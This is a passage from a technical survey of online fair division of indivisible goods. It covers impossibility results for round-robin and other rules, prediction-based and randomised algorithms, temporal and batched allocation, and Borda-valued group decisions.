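The difference grows with the number of cycles. If the pattern continues for 100 cycles, a single draw gives Ann either 0 or 1,000. With 100 separate draws, she gets between 350 and 650 more than 99% of the time. However, she is more than one item short of her proportional share of 500 about 38% of the time, so Prop1 often fails. PPS always holds because each agent still has one turn per cycle.

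Redrawing does not reduce the spread for every arrival order. If four items worth 10, 0, 0 and 10 to Ann arrive in that order, a single draw gives her 10 whether she is first or second. With a new draw for the second cycle, she may get 0, 10 or 20. Redrawing protects agents against an arrival pattern that happens to line up with a fixed order, but here the fixed order already guarantees Ann one of the two items she values.

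These averages also assume that the arrivals do not depend on the draw. After one cycle of a fixed order, everybody knows who will make each later decision, so a person who controls the agenda can save the important decisions for a friend's turns. Redrawing the order in each cycle only partly prevents this, because the last turn of a cycle always goes to the one agent who has not yet had a turn. A separate draw for every decision makes each turn unpredictable and keeps the average, but agents may then get unequal numbers of turns, so it does not guarantee PPS. *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division* (2025) shows that random allocation can achieve a non-trivial fraction of Prop1 when the arrivals do not react to the draws.

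### No online rule can guarantee a fraction of RRS

Kahana and Hazon prove that no deterministic online rule can guarantee any constant fraction of RRS, even if it looks at how much each agent has received so far and compensates those who have been unlucky. Their proof uses an opponent who chooses each new item after seeing who got the earlier ones. A deterministic rule always responds to the same arrivals in the same way, so the opponent could also work out the whole sequence in advance.

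Suppose a rule guarantees every agent a fraction α of her RRS, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The opponent needs only two agents and three items, even if the rule is given the number of items in advance. In this case, an agent's RRS is her second-highest item value. The first item is worth 1 to both agents. Suppose the rule gives it to Ann; if it goes to Bo, the same argument works with the names exchanged. The opponent continues as follows.

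| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3, if Ann got item 2 | Item 3, if Bo got item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 1 | 2/α | 0 | 4/α² |
| Bo's value | 1 | α/2 | 0 | 4/α² |

The rule now has three possibilities:

1. **Ann gets item 2.** The third item is worthless, so Bo ends with 0. His values are 1, α/2 and 0, so his RRS is α/2, and he has no positive fraction of it.
2. **Bo gets item 2 and Ann gets item 3.** Bo ends with α/2. His second-highest value is now 1, so the rule promised him α, which is twice what he has.
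3. **Bo gets items 2 and 3.** Ann ends with 1. Her second-highest value is now 2/α, so the rule promised her 2, which is again twice what she has.

For a promise of 10%, item 2 is worth 20 to Ann and 0.05 to Bo, and item 3 is worth 400 to both. The rule has to give item 2 to Bo in case nothing else of value arrives. Item 3 then becomes the most valuable item for both agents, so their previous favourites drop to second place and count towards RRS. Ann's previous favourite was item 2, which Bo has, and Bo's was item 1, which Ann has.

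The result extends to stronger standards. The maximin share is never smaller than RRS, so no deterministic online rule can guarantee a constant fraction of it either. With two agents, EF1 would guarantee two thirds of RRS, so EF1 is also impossible. Neoh, Peters and Teh (2025) rule out even approximate EF1 in *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, using a very similar sequence. The items are worth 1, K and K to Ann and 1, 1/K and K to Bo, where K is large. If the rule splits the first two items, one agent ends with only 1/K of what that agent would need for EF1.

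### Why Prop1 is impossible online

Kahana and Hazon also prove that no deterministic online rule satisfies Prop1. They measure how close an agent is to a violation by a quantity we call her slack, which is her utility so far, plus the most she could gain by changing one decision, minus her proportional share of everything that has arrived. Prop1 holds for her as long as her slack is not negative. A rule that satisfies Prop1 has to keep both agents' slack at 0 or above after every arrival, because all later items might be worthless.

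With two agents, an item worth v to Ann adds v/2 to her proportional share, so her slack rises by v/2 if she gets it. If she misses it and has already missed an item worth at least v, her slack falls by v/2.

The opponent presents the items in pairs. The first item of each pair is worth 1 to both agents. The second is worth 1 to the agent who got the first and 7/8 to the other.

Suppose the rule always gives one item of each pair to each agent. The agent who got the first item gains 1/2 and then loses 1/2, so her slack does not change. The other loses 1/2 and then gains only 7/16, so her slack falls by 1/16. Neither agent could gain more than 1 by changing one decision, so after k pairs their combined slack is at most 2 − k/16. After 33 pairs this bound is negative, so at least one agent's outcome violates Prop1.

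A rule can avoid this decline by giving both items of a pair to the same agent, so the opponent needs a second trap. Suppose that Ann gets both items of the first pair. Bo has nothing, his proportional share is 15/16, and one change could gain him 1, so his slack is 1/16. The opponent then abandons the pairs and presents three items with values such as these:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
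|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bo's value | 1 | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The rule has to give Bo item 3, which is worth slightly more than twice his slack. Without it, his proportional share would be 1.0025, and one more item would bring him to only 1. Receiving item 3 roughly doubles his slack, but the value of the next item also doubles, so the rule has to give him items 4 and 5 for the same reason. Ann is left with the first two items, which are together worth 2 to her. Her proportional share is 16, and one more item would bring her to only 12.

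Kahana and Hazon prove that this trap works whenever an agent's slack is less than one eighth of the most she could gain from one change and at least three items have yet to arrive. The fraction is one eighth because the three items are worth about two, four and eight times her slack, and each must be worth less to her than the best item she has missed.

If the rule has split all the earlier pairs, an agent who gets neither item of the next pair has a slack of at most 1/16, but one change could gain her 1, so the trap works against her. To avoid the trap, the rule has to split every pair, and then it fails because of the slow decline. The whole sequence has 69 items, made up of 33 pairs and three items reserved for the trap.

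### An objection to the Prop1 proof

Neoh and colleagues agree that Prop1 is impossible online, but they reject this proof, which is Theorem 13 in Kahana and Hazon's paper. They make two objections:

- They attribute to Kahana and Hazon the claim that no online rule can satisfy Prop1 on the sequence of pairs. They point out that a simple rule does so by giving two items to the first agent, the next two to the second, and so on.
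- They object that the induction in the proof fails because its base case, t = 0, is not true.

The first objection is right about the pairs. After every four items, each agent has received items worth 2 to her and missed items worth 1.875, so both have their proportional shares. At every point in between, one more item is enough for each agent to reach her share.

However, Kahana and Hazon assume that a rule satisfies Prop1 on all sequences, and use the three-item trap to show that such a rule could never give both items of a pair to one agent. They do not claim that the pairs alone defeat every rule. The rule that Neoh and colleagues propose does give both items of the first pair to one agent, and it fails on the five items in the table above. Ann gets items 1, 2 and 5, and Bo gets items 3 and 4. Bo's items are worth 0.39 to him, and adding item 1 would bring him to 1.39, just below his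 proportional share of 1.3925.

The second objection also fails. The induction shows that if the rule has split the first t pairs, it must also split the next one. When t = 0, there are no earlier pairs, so the assumption is automatically true, and the general step, using the trap, proves that the rule must split the first pair.

The proof is therefore sound. The misunderstanding may have arisen because the sketch in the main text of Kahana and Hazon's paper leaves out the trap, which appears only in the appendix.

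Neoh and colleagues' own proof starts from a 2018 result by Benadè and colleagues. For two agents and items worth at most 1, an opponent can make one agent's envy grow without limit as more items arrive, at a rate of about √T. Prop1 does not allow this. Let Ann's bundle be worth u to her and Bo's be worth w. If one more item, worth at most 1, would bring her to her proportional share, then

u + 1 ≥ (u + w)/2, and so w − u ≤ 2.

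Under Prop1, her envy can therefore never exceed 2, so a long enough sequence must violate Prop1. This proof is shorter than Kahana and Hazon's, which constructs its sequence from scratch, but it relies on the earlier envy result.

### No positive fraction of Prop1

Both proofs leave open whether an online rule could guarantee some smaller fraction of Prop1. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, prove that no deterministic online rule can guarantee any positive constant fraction. This holds for two or more agents, even if the rule knows in advance how many items will arrive. Allowing each agent a larger fixed number of extra items does not help.

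For two agents and a promised fraction α, the opponent tracks each agent's relative slack, which is her slack for this weaker standard divided by the value of the best item she has missed. If both agents' relative slack is below α/2, the opponent adds one more item, worth as much to each agent as the best item she has missed. Whichever agent does not get it falls below the promised fraction.

To reach this position, the opponent first offers an item that is worth little to Ann and far more to Bo than any item he has missed. If Ann gets it, Bo's relative slack is at most slightly above 1 − α/2, however large it was before. If Bo gets it, Ann's relative slack falls, and the opponent makes another such offer. The rule cannot keep giving these items to Bo, because Ann's relative slack would eventually become negative.

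The opponent then offers a short series of items, each worth as much to Bo as the best item he has missed. Their value to Ann is small but rises so steeply that she loses more by missing one than she gained from all the earlier ones. If Bo gets one of these items, Ann's relative slack falls overall, and the opponent starts again. If Ann gets them all, Bo's relative slack drops below α/2. If Ann's is still too high, the opponent can lower it with one more item and repeat the process. Each repetition lowers Ann's relative slack by at least a fixed amount, so after finitely many items both agents' relative slack is below α/2.

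Neoh and Teh show that random choices do not help against an opponent who sees each allocation before choosing the next item. Their argument covers every possible sequence of recipients, so the opponent defeats a randomised rule with certainty.

The best possible guarantee still depends on the number of items, because the opponent needs a longer sequence to rule out a smaller guarantee. *Online Fair Division* (Du and Sun, 2026) shows that for a fixed number of agents, the best fraction of Prop1 that a deterministic rule can guarantee shrinks at a rate close to 1/log T, much more slowly than online round-robin's n/(T − p).

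## What other rules achieve when goods arrive over time

Online round-robin ignores what agents have already received, but another rule could compensate those who have had bad luck. When all agents value every item alike, giving each arriving item to whoever has the least valuable bundle avoids the failure entirely. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division is then EF1 after every arrival. Each agent's bundle was the least valuable just before her latest item arrived, so removing that item ends any envy of her. Online round-robin fails even with identical valuations, because if items worth 0 and 10 to both Ann and Bo arrive alternately, one of them gets only the items worth 0.

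When agents value items differently, they may disagree about who has the least. The fairness a rule can achieve then depends on how much information is available about later items and whether allocations can be delayed until they arrive.

### EF1 without knowledge of the future

Neoh and colleagues prove that, for larger groups too, no deterministic rule can guarantee any positive fraction of EF1. With three agents, the opponent needs only four items to defeat a guarantee of more than 10% of EF1.

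| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bo | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cy | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Ann gets item 1. If she gets item 2 as well, nothing else of value arrives. Bo then has nothing, although Ann's bundle is worth something to him even without its better item. The rule must therefore give item 2 to somebody else, say Bo, and the opponent sends items 3 and 4. Every way of allocating them fails:

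- **Bo gets at least one of them and Ann gets neither.** Ann has 1, and Bo's bundle is worth at least 10 to her after she removes an item.
- **Ann and Bo get one each.** Cy has nothing, and Ann has two items that he values at 1 each.
- **Bo gets neither.** Bo has 0.1, and Ann or Cy has two items that are worth at least 1 each to him.

Replacing 10 with a larger number K, and 0.1 with 1/K, rules out any fraction above 1/K. For n agents, the opponent ends with n − 1 items like items 3 and 4. Since K can be arbitrarily large, no deterministic online rule can guarantee any positive fraction of EF1 when valuations differ, so replacing round-robin with another such rule would not provide that guarantee.

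### Two answers about Prop1

*Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division* left open whether a deterministic rule can guarantee a useful fraction of Prop1 against an opponent who reacts to its choices. Two papers from September 2026 give different but compatible answers.

Neoh and Teh show that no fixed fraction, such as 10%, can be guaranteed for every number of items. Du and Sun's rule guarantees a fraction that shrinks as the sequence grows but is at least a constant times 1/log(nT). The rule works without T being known in advance.

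Du and Sun's rule tracks each agent's shortfall, which is the gap between a target fraction of everything that has arrived and what she has received, measured in units of the most valuable item she has seen so far. The penalty for a shortfall grows exponentially with its size, and each item goes to the agent whose penalty would be reduced most by receiving it rather than missing it. Online round-robin makes no such correction, so its guaranteed fraction, n/(T − p), falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. Much of its weakness on Prop1 therefore comes from the rule itself rather than from goods arriving over time.

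Du and Sun also show that for large T no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 4n · log log T / log T. This limit is mostly of theoretical interest, because with two agents and natural logarithms it drops below 1 only after about 200 billion items.

### Knowing each agent's highest value

A rule can do much better if it is given Mᵢ, the value of agent i's best item to her, for every agent, even without the item's arrival time. Since this item is certain to arrive, it will either add to her utility or be an item she misses, which Prop1 allows her to add. The rule can therefore count Mᵢ towards her Prop1 guarantee from the start.

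Neoh and Teh give a simple rule that uses this credit to guarantee half of Prop1. Let ρ = 1/(2n), and define agent i's slack as

sᵢ = (Mᵢ + Bᵢ − ρDᵢ) / Mᵢ.

Bᵢ is agent i's value for her bundle, excluding the first item worth Mᵢ to arrive, if she received it. Dᵢ is her value for everything that has arrived, plus Mᵢ if no item worth Mᵢ has arrived yet. The rule gives each item to whichever agent makes the sum of 1/sᵢ over all agents smallest. An agent whose slack sᵢ is close to 0 adds a very large term to this sum, so the rule protects her.

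The sum never rises above its starting value of n/(1 − ρ). To see why, let z be the item's value to an agent divided by her Mᵢ, or 0 if it is her first item worth Mᵢ. If she received the item with probability ρ(1 + (1 − ρ)z/sᵢ), her term would stay the same on average. Since z is at most 1, these probabilities add up to at most

ρn + ρ(1 − ρ) · n/(1 − ρ) = 2ρn = 1.

A lottery with at least these chances is therefore possible, and it would not raise the sum on average. So at least one choice of recipient does not raise the sum, and the rule picks the best one. Every slack stays positive, so at the end Mᵢ + Bᵢ is more than ρDᵢ, which is half of agent i's proportional share.

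In the six-item example, ρ is 1/4, Ann's highest value is 10 and Bo's is 9. Ann gets the item in a tie.

| Item | Ann's value | Bo's value | Sum if Ann gets it | Sum if Bo gets it | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.53 | Bo |
| g2 | 10 | 9 | 2.53 | 2.53 | Ann |
| g3 | 0 | 1 | 2.57 | 2.42 | Bo |
| g4 | 10 | 9 | 2.17 | 2.60 | Ann |
| g5 | 0 | 1 | 2.23 | 2.00 | Bo |
| g6 | 10 | 9 | 2.44 | 1.47 | Bo |

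Ann ends with 20 and Bo with 12, which fully satisfies Prop1 and gives each of them their maximin share. Online round-robin left one of them with 0 or 3.

Neoh and Teh replace the penalty 1/sᵢ with a different one and raise the guarantee to 19/30 of Prop1, or about 63%, for any number n of agents. The best earlier guarantee from the same information was 1/n. Du and Sun independently reached one half, and they prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 1 − 1/33,152 of Prop1, even for two agents.

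Neoh and Teh's method still guarantees two agents about 38% of Prop1 when the predictions may be up to twice the true maximum. Du and Sun combine their two rules into one that guarantees half of Prop1 when the predictions are right and a fraction proportional to 1/log(nT) when they are wrong. However, knowing the highest values is not enough to guarantee any fraction of EF1.

### Knowing totals or lists of values

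Neoh and colleagues show that a rule can guarantee Prop1 if each agent's total value for all the items is known in advance. Among the agents who are not yet secure, the rule gives each item to the one who values it most as a fraction of her total. An agent becomes secure once the value of her bundle, plus (n − 1)/n times the value of the best item among those she has missed and the current one, reaches her proportional share. For two agents, this rule also guarantees EF1. With three or more, knowing the totals is not enough to guarantee any positive fraction of EF1.

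A list of each agent's values, without the order in which they will come, is enough to bring back the guarantees of offline round-robin on shares. Neoh and colleagues do this by simulating turns:

1. Start with the order of turns for offline round-robin.
2. When an item arrives, use its real values. For the items still to come, assume that every agent ranks them in the same order, and fill in the remaining values on her list from highest to lowest.
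3. Simulate the remaining turns, with each agent picking her best available item.
4. Give the new item to the agent who picks it in the simulation, and cross off the turn she used.

Each agent ends with at least her round-robin share (RRS). The same method works for any other share that an offline division can always give every agent, including slightly more than 3/4 of the maximin share. For three or more agents, nobody yet knows whether lists of values are enough to guarantee EF1.

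In the six-item example, the rule based on totals and the simulated turns both give Ann 20 and Bo 11, the same totals as offline round-robin with Ann first. Offline round-robin needs the items available to compare, but its RRS guarantee requires only knowing what values to expect.

### When the opponent cannot react

Arrivals often do not depend on who received earlier items. Passengers, for example, request rides without knowing which driver got the last one. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge, 2026) therefore studies an opponent who must fix the whole sequence of items before the rule makes any random choices. Only randomised rules benefit from this restriction, because the opponent can still predict what a deterministic rule will do.

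Giving each item to a random agent guarantees a fraction of Prop1 of order 1/log(n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. Cohen and colleagues improve on this with a rule called Deficit Allocation, which favours agents who have been unlucky. For each item, it works as follows:

1. Find the scale on which each interested agent values the item. Scales run from one power of two to the next, so an item worth 9 is on the scale from 8 to 16.
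2. Look up each interested agent's deficit y on that scale, which starts at 0, and give her the weight exp(((4/3)^y − 1)/3).
3. Draw the recipient at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
4. If j agents want the item, add 1/j to the deficit of each of them on her scale.
5. Subtract 6 from the recipient's deficit, or set it to 0 if it would become negative.

Suppose Ann and Bo want every item and each values them all on one scale. If Ann misses the first item, her deficit is 0.5 and her chance of getting the next is 51%. Her chance rises to 74% after ten misses in a row and to 99.6% after 20. Because the scales are separate, a run of teaspoons cannot compensate an agent for missing a house.

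#### Why deficits lead to Prop1

Let μ be the value an agent would have if the interested agents divided each item equally among themselves, which is at least her proportional share. Each item she receives cancels at most 6 units of deficit, and values on one scale differ by less than a factor of two. Therefore

μ ≤ 12 · (her utility) + 2 · (the sum, over her scales, of the lowest value on the scale times her deficit).

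Cohen and colleagues prove that a deficit reaches y with probability at most exp(1 − (4/3)^y), which becomes tiny very quickly. The lowest values on the scales halve from one scale to the next, so they add up to at most twice the value of her best item. With probability at least 1 − δ, every agent then satisfies

μ ≤ 12 · (her utility) + 4B · (her best item), where B = ln(1 + 2 ln(2n/δ)) / ln(4/3).

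Each agent's best item is either already in her bundle or can be the one item that Prop1 lets her add. Every agent therefore gets at least a 1/(12 + 4B) approximation of Prop1, which is of order 1/log log(n/δ) and does not depend on the number of items.

For ten agents and a 99% chance of success, Deficit Allocation guarantees only about 2% of Prop1. Online round-robin's guarantee of n/(T − p) holds with certainty and is higher until there are about 560 items. Deficit Allocation's guarantee barely changes with the number of agents, though, and is still 1.6% for a million agents.

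Cohen and colleagues also show that, for groups of at least 48 agents and a wide range of δ, a rule based only on which agents want an item, and not on how much they want it, cannot do better than order 1/log(n/δ). This limit applies to online round-robin, however the agents draw the order. But with a random order, online round-robin gives each agent at least her proportional share on average, which Deficit Allocation can fail to do even with two agents and two items.

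#### Why EF1 remains out of reach

Randomisation helps much less with EF1. A small example shows the difficulty. Before the start, the opponent tosses one coin to decide which of Ann and Bo is the "keen" agent, and another to decide the value of the third and last item. The first item is worth 1 to both. The second is worth K to the keen agent and 1/K to the other, where K is large. The third is worth either 0 to both or K to both.

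The rule gives the first item to the keen agent with probability 1/2, because that agent cannot yet be identified. It must then assign the second item before the third is revealed. The division fails if the keen agent gets the second item and the third is worthless, or if the other agent gets the second item and the third is worth K. Averaged over the coin tosses, the rule therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so on at least one of the four fixed sequences its success probability is at most 3/4.

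With larger groups, the opponent can make the rule take many such gambles at once. Cohen and colleagues secretly divide the agents into groups and end the sequence with one item per group, which is either valuable to that group or nearly worthless to everybody. The rule has given out n items by then. If it left many agents with nothing, they need their groups' last items to be valuable. If it gave almost everybody something, only a few of the last items can be valuable without causing lasting envy. Either way, the rule succeeds only if many independent coin tosses go in its favour. So for every randomised rule and every positive fraction of EF1, there is a fixed sequence on which the probability of achieving that fraction is at most exponentially small in n.

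This result concerns very large groups, since the explicit bound in the proof falls below 1 only with almost 200,000 agents. For smaller groups, Cohen and colleagues cite Chen and Long's bound of (n + 1)/(2n), which is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 as n grows.

### EF1 at every moment

If the group knows all the items and their values in advance, it can achieve EF1 at the end by working out the offline round-robin division and handing over each item when it arrives. But the division may be unfair in the meantime. Suppose four items arrive one at a time, worth 5, 3, 4 and 2 in that order to both Ann and Bo. Offline round-robin with Ann first gives her the items worth 5 and 3, and gives Bo those worth 4 and 2. After two arrivals, Ann has both items and Bo has nothing.

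In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024) require the division of the first t items to be EF1 for every t from 1 to T. A method that He and co-authors published in 2019 always achieves this for two agents. The plan gives each item to an agent whom the other does not envy. If the two ever envy each other, they swap everything they have received since the last time neither envied the other.

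For example, suppose the first item is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bo, and the second is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bo. The plan gives the first item to Ann, then the second to Bo because nobody envies him. Each now prefers the other's item, so they swap. The swap happens in the plan, before anyone receives an item, so the method has to know about later items in advance.

With three or more agents, an allocation that is EF1 at every moment may not exist, even if all arrivals are known in advance. A counterexample by He and co-authors has three agents and 23 items. Elkind and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an allocation exists is NP-hard, and show that one always exists in some simpler cases, such as when there are only two types of item.

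Even for two agents, EF1 at every moment can conflict with Pareto optimality. Suppose the first two items are worth 3 each to Ann and 1 each to Bo, and the next two are worth 2 each to Ann and 4 each to Bo. Ann and Bo must split the first pair, because otherwise one would have two items and the other none. They must then split the second pair too, so each ends with a value of 5. Both would be better off if Ann took the first pair and Bo the second, which would give them 6 and 8.

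### Taking turns within each day

Items may arrive in batches, as when a food bank receives several donations on the same day. Offline round-robin then works within each day, since the agents can compare that day's items. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) ask in *Temporal Fair Division* whether the division can be fair both within each day and over the whole period.

The requirement within each day is EF1 for every additive valuation consistent with the agents' rankings. Any recursively balanced picking sequence achieves this. The overall result depends on who picks first each day. If each day brings one valuable item and the order never changes, the same agent always gets that item. Alternating the order does not help if valuable items arrive only every other day.

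Cookson and colleagues use their knowledge of the future to choose the order for each day:

1. For each day, replace the real items with imaginary ones that everybody ranks alike. The best imaginary item is worth as much to each agent as her favourite real item that day, the next as much as her second favourite, and so on.
2. Divide each day's imaginary items into blocks of n, from best to worst. Using an algorithm by Biswas and Barman, find a division of all the imaginary items that is EF1 over the whole period and gives each agent at most one item per block.
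3. Turn this division into an order of picks. Whoever has the best imaginary item of a day picks first that day, whoever has the next picks second, and so on.
4. On each day, the agents pick real items in that order.

Each block becomes a cycle of turns, so each day's allocation is fair by rankings. The agent who picks j-th on a given day gets an item at least as good as her j-th favourite of that day's items, so she values it at least as much as the matching imaginary item.

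This alone does not prove Prop1, because a more valuable bundle can leave less valuable items outside it. But if the best item outside her real bundle is worth less than the best one outside her imaginary bundle, her real bundle already contains every real item worth more than the best one it leaves out. In either case, her real bundle plus one item is worth at least as much as her imaginary bundle plus one item. The imaginary division is EF1 and therefore satisfies Prop1, so the real one does too.

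Suppose Ann and Bo's six items arrive over three days, with g1 and g2 on the first, g3 and g4 on the second, and g5 and g6 on the third. If Ann picks first every day, she ends with 30 and Bo with 3. The method gives one agent the first pick on two days and the other agent the first pick on the remaining day. If Ann picks first on two days, she ends with 20 and Bo with 11, the same totals as in offline round-robin with Ann first.

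For two agents, Cookson and colleagues achieve both fairness by rankings within each day and EF1 after every day. For each day, they prepare two divisions of the items such that neither agent would envy the other if the same items came twice and the agents divided them once each way. They then choose between the two divisions according to who currently envies whom. With more than two agents, EF1 after every day is sometimes impossible, because each day may bring only one item.

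### Waiting before handing items out

A group that can wait before handing out items may not need to know what will arrive later. Elkind and colleagues show that if the group hands out items on only two occasions, using offline round-robin both times and reversing the order the second time, the division is EF1 after each occasion. Suppose Ann picks before Bo the first time. She does not envy his first batch. She may envy his second, but removing his first pick from that batch ends that envy, and so any envy of his whole bundle. Bo does not envy Ann's second batch, so removing her first pick from the first batch ends any envy he has of her bundle.

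Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling*, allow a group to hand out an item in any of r rounds, starting with the one in which it arrives. If r is at least T/2, where T is now the number of rounds, the two-batch method gives EF1 after every round. The group waits until halfway, hands out everything that has arrived, and hands out the rest at the end. If the same items arrive in every round, Choi and Li show that an r of at least n/2 is enough, however many rounds there are.

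*Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers* (Amanatidis, Giaconi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how many items the group can hold at once, but not for how long. If each agent uses at most k different values, room for (n − 1)k items is enough to guarantee EF1 at every step. The rule needs no information about the future, and this limit does not depend on how many items arrive.

Suppose two agents each use only two values, as Ann and Bo do, and can store two items. When a third item arrives, Ann must value at least two of the three equally. Bo takes the one he prefers of those two, and Ann takes the other. Neither envies the other's new item, and one item remains in storage. After two more items arrive, they repeat the process. If two items are left at the end, they take one each. In the six-item example, this can give Ann 20 and Bo 11, and they would need to store only two items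 however long the pattern continued.

Seeing later items helps much less when each item must be allocated on arrival. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that no rule shown the next k − 3 items can guarantee any positive fraction of EF1 at every step, even for two agents. In the proof, an opponent sends items that are each worth many times the previous one, which forces the rule to alternate between the agents. The opponent then chooses the last three items to break the guarantee.

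If agents use many different values, the room needed for exact EF1 grows with k. Amanatidis and colleagues also give a version for all additive valuations of goods, but its guarantee weakens as the ratio between an agent's highest and lowest positive values grows.

### The guarantees compared

In the next table, "none" means that no positive fraction is possible. Unless it says otherwise, each guarantee applies to the final division.

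| Procedure | What it knows or may do | EF1 | Prop1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline round-robin | All items are available from the start | Yes | Yes |
| Online round-robin | Knows nothing about later items | None | n/(T − p) |
| Du and Sun's rule | Knows nothing about later items | None | Order 1/log(nT) |
| Neoh and Teh's rule | Knows each agent's highest value | None | 19/30 |
| Neoh and colleagues' rule for totals | Knows each agent's total value | Two agents: yes; more: none | Yes |
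| Deficit Allocation | Draws lots; the opponent cannot react | No guarantee with high probability | Order 1/log log(n/δ), with probability 1 − δ |
| He and co-authors' plan for two agents | Knows all later items | Yes, at every moment | Yes |
| Cookson and colleagues' daily turns | Knows all later items; they come in daily batches | Yes, within each day | Yes |
| Amanatidis and colleagues' buffer | Can hold (n − 1)k items; agents use at most k values | Yes, at every moment | Yes |

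## Borda scores within each decision

When agents value every decision by Borda scores, each turn is worth m − 1 to the agent who takes it, so the order in which decisions arrive cannot make her turns less valuable. Online round-robin therefore regains the guarantees of the offline version. Borda scores also allow some rules to do better than taking turns.

### Why the two versions coincide

On every turn of offline round-robin, the agent whose turn it is can get a score of m − 1 from any open decision, so all the open decisions tie. If agents break ties in favour of the earliest decision, they settle decision 1 on turn 1, decision 2 on turn 2, and so on, as in the online version.

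With Borda scores, an agent's round-robin share (RRS), pessimistic proportional share (PPS) and maximin share (MMS) all equal p(m − 1). Online round-robin always guarantees PPS, so it also guarantees RRS and MMS in this case.

A different tie rule can still change the outcome. Suppose Ann and Bo choose among four restaurants in each of two weeks. Both rank pizza first in week 1. In week 2, Ann ranks pizza first and sushi last, while Bo ranks sushi first and pizza last. If Ann goes first and claims week 1, they eat pizza in week 1 and sushi in week 2, so Ann scores 3 and Bo scores 6. If she claims week 2, they eat pizza both weeks, because Bo also chooses it in week 1, so Ann scores 6 and Bo scores 3. Knowing the later decisions can therefore help Ann, but only if she considers what Bo will choose. Offline round-robin has her compare only her own best-case values, which are equal here.

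The two versions coincide whenever each agent values her favourite equally in every decision, regardless of how she values the lower-ranked options. For example, an agent could assign 10 points to her first choice, 3 to her second and none to the rest. The value of a favourite can differ between agents.

### The shortfall from the proportional share

Every agent's proportional share is T(m − 1)/n. Let s be the remainder when n divides T, so that T = pn + s. An agent with p turns gets at least p(m − 1), and so she falls short of her share by at most

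T(m − 1)/n − p(m − 1) = s(m − 1)/n.

The shortfall is zero when n divides T, and it is always below m − 1 because s is at most n − 1. The s agents at the front of the order have an extra turn and always reach their share. Online, the same formula holds after every arrival, with the number of decisions so far in place of T, so every agent has her proportional share at the end of each cycle.

With three agents and five options, a turn is worth 4.

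| Decisions | Proportional share | Turns for 1st, 2nd, 3rd place | Guaranteed utility | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 1, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 9.33 | 3, 2, 2 | 12, 8, 8 | 1.33 |

An agent suffers the whole shortfall only if the others always choose her last-ranked option. Kahana and Hazon construct such a case with n − 1 decisions, so the last agent gets no turn. The other agents all rank the options the same way, and she ranks them in the opposite order. She ends with 0, although her share is (n − 1)(m − 1)/n. With five options, her share is 2 for two agents, 3.6 for ten and 3.96 for a hundred. The share approaches m − 1 as n grows, so no bound below m − 1 holds for groups of every size.

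### Equal stakes and Prop1

In general, an outcome can satisfy RRS and still fail Prop1. This cannot happen when all of an agent's best-case values equal some number b. Let u be her utility, and suppose it is at least her RRS, which is pb. The decision that gives her least is worth at most the average, u/T. If that decision changes to her favourite, her utility is at least

u − u/T + b ≥ pb(1 − 1/T) + b = (p + 1 − p/T)b.

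Since p/T is at most 1/n, this is at least (p + 1 − 1/n)b. Her proportional share, Tb/n, is at most the same amount because T is at most pn + n − 1.

This settles a special case of the question that Conitzer and colleagues left open, whether Pareto optimality, RRS and Prop1 can always hold together. Leximin scaled by RRS satisfies the first two, and under equal stakes it also satisfies Prop1. Kahana and Hazon established the result for Borda valuations with a different proof.

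### Two favourites or two compromises

Round-robin is still not Pareto optimal. Kahana and Hazon show this with two agents who face the same four options twice, here as restaurants:

| | Pizza | Thai | Curry | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bo | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If Ann and Bo take turns choosing, they have pizza one week and sushi the other, and each gets a total score of 3. Two Thai dinners would give them 4 each. Changing either dinner alone would hurt whoever chose it, so both have to give up their favourites for both to gain.

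Leximin chooses Thai both times. It needs no scaling here, because all agents have the same proportional share and the same RRS.

### The counting lemma

Kahana and Hazon prove that such compromises are always available to some extent. However the agents split m − 1 points among themselves in whole numbers, with xᵢ points for agent i, some option is worth at least xᵢ to every agent i.

The proof is a counting argument. Agent i rules out the options worth less than xᵢ to her. Under Borda valuations those are worth 0, 1, …, xᵢ − 1, so she rules out exactly xᵢ options. Together the agents rule out at most m − 1 of the m options, which leaves at least one.

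With four restaurants, there are 3 points to split. If Ann gets 2 and Bo gets 1, Ann rules out sushi and curry, Bo rules out pizza, and Thai remains. If Ann gets all 3, she rules out everything except pizza. A turn in round-robin is therefore the most uneven split, with all the points going to one agent. When there is one more option than there are agents, the points can be split evenly, one per agent, because some option is nobody's last choice.

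The lemma fails for items, where an agent values every option at 0 except the one that gives her the item. She has to rule out the other n − 1 options to secure even one point, and no option gives a point to two agents.

### Online leximin

As each decision arrives, online leximin adds each option's values to the agents' totals so far and picks the option whose resulting totals are best by the leximin comparison. Kahana and Hazon use the counting lemma to prove that this brings every agent within 1 of her proportional share.

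After t decisions, the group has had t(m − 1) points to split. Let q be the quotient and r the remainder when n divides this number. The claim is that every agent then has at least q, and that at least r agents have more than q. It is trivially true at the start, and each further decision preserves it:

1. Credit r agents who have more than q with q + 1 points, and credit everyone else with q. The credits add up to t(m − 1), and nobody's credit exceeds her actual total.
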